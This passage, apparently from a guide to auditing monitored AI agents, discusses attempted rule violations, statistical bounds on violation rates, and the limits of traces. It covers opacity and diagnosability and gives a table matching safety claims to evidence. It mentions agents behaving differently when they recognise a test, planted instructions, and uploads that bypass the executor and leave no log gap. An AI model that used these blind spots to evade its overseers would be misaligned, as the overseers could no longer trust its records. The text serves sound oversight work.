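Agent A never tried to break the rule, but it had only 60 opportunities, so the 95% upper bound on its rate of attempts is about 5% (3/60). Agent B tried 12 times, in 0.3% of its opportunities, and the upper bound on its rate is about 0.5%. The evidence that Agent B tends to comply is therefore stronger, even though Agent A appears to be better behaved.

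Blocked attempts don't always reflect badly on the agent. Some will be false alarms, and others will result from planted instructions. An agent may also request a doubtful action because it expects the monitor to block anything forbidden, as an employee might submit an expense claim and leave the accounts department to decide. The auditor has to read a sample of the attempts to find out what caused them.

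Even if the log contains no attempts, it doesn't show what the agent would do without the monitor. The agent may have received a description of the monitor in its prompt, or learned from one refusal not to try again in that run. If the executor offers no tool for outside email, the agent had no way to try sending any. If the monitor ends a run at the first refusal, nobody knows what the agent would have done next. A company that removes its monitor because "it never blocks anything" is relying on evidence from runs in which the monitor was present.

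To see how the agent behaves when nothing blocks its actions, the company can run it in an isolated copy of the office, with fake files and clients, and set the monitor only to record. This gives the most direct evidence available, but the agent may recognise that it is being tested. The company should also check that the monitor is working, since a disconnected monitor will record no attempts even if the agent makes them.

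### What one trace leaves out

A single trace can't show whether information leaked, because a rule against leaks is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs. In Bollig's account, a secret event is *opaque* if, whatever the observer has received so far, some possible run without the event would have looked the same, so the observer can't know that the event happened. To find out whether the scheduling assistant keeps the confidential interview opaque, the auditor needs to compare runs that differ only in the secret.

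Events that no sensor records are also missing from the trace, although the auditor can sometimes infer them. Bollig calls a system *diagnosable* for a fault if the observer eventually knows about the fault whenever it has occurred. Suppose a script uploads a file and the log doesn't record the upload. Whether anyone can find out depends on what follows:

- If nothing recorded later depends on the upload, the trace is identical to that of a harmless run, and no analysis can distinguish them.
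- If the outside server always sends a receipt and the log records it, the receipt reveals the upload. But the receipt could take an hour or a month, so a clean log this week proves little about this week.
- If the log leaves a blank entry where an ordinary event should be, an observer who counts the steps can notice it.

The company should number every event, including those whose contents it doesn't keep, so that a missing event leaves a gap in the numbers. This works only if the event passes through the component that assigns the numbers, so an upload that bypassed the executor would leave no gap.

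The trace also omits harm that the rule doesn't mention. In the compliant run, the agent sends the client a price list before it opens the merger plan. If the list is last year's, the company may have to honour the old prices, even though every action obeyed the office rule. The company will probably learn of the mistake from the client rather than the monitor.

### Matching claims to evidence

An auditor should start by asking for the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how far the trials depended on one another. With both counts, the auditor can compare each claim with the evidence needed to support it.

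| Claim | Evidence it requires | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "This run complied" | A finished run, a complete trace, correct facts and a rule with an exact meaning | A verdict of "undecided" |
| "This run leaked no secret" | Other runs in which only the secret differs | One trace, however complete |
| "This system cannot do X" | A proof that covers every run, with evidence that its assumptions hold for the deployed system, including complete mediation and faithful observation | Any number of clean runs |
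| "This system does X in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs" | About 30,000 independent clean runs of the current version on tasks like those to come, and the monitor's recall | 30,000 variations on a few tasks, or runs from before a change of tools |
| "This agent tends to comply" | Attempted violations, including blocked ones, as a share of the runs that gave the agent an opportunity | A log without executed violations |
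| "This agent would comply without the monitor" | Runs without enforcement in a safe copy of the workplace, and reasons to think the agent didn't recognise the test | A log without blocked attempts |
| "These runs did no harm" | Reports from the people affected, and records kept outside the agent's system | Compliance with the rule |
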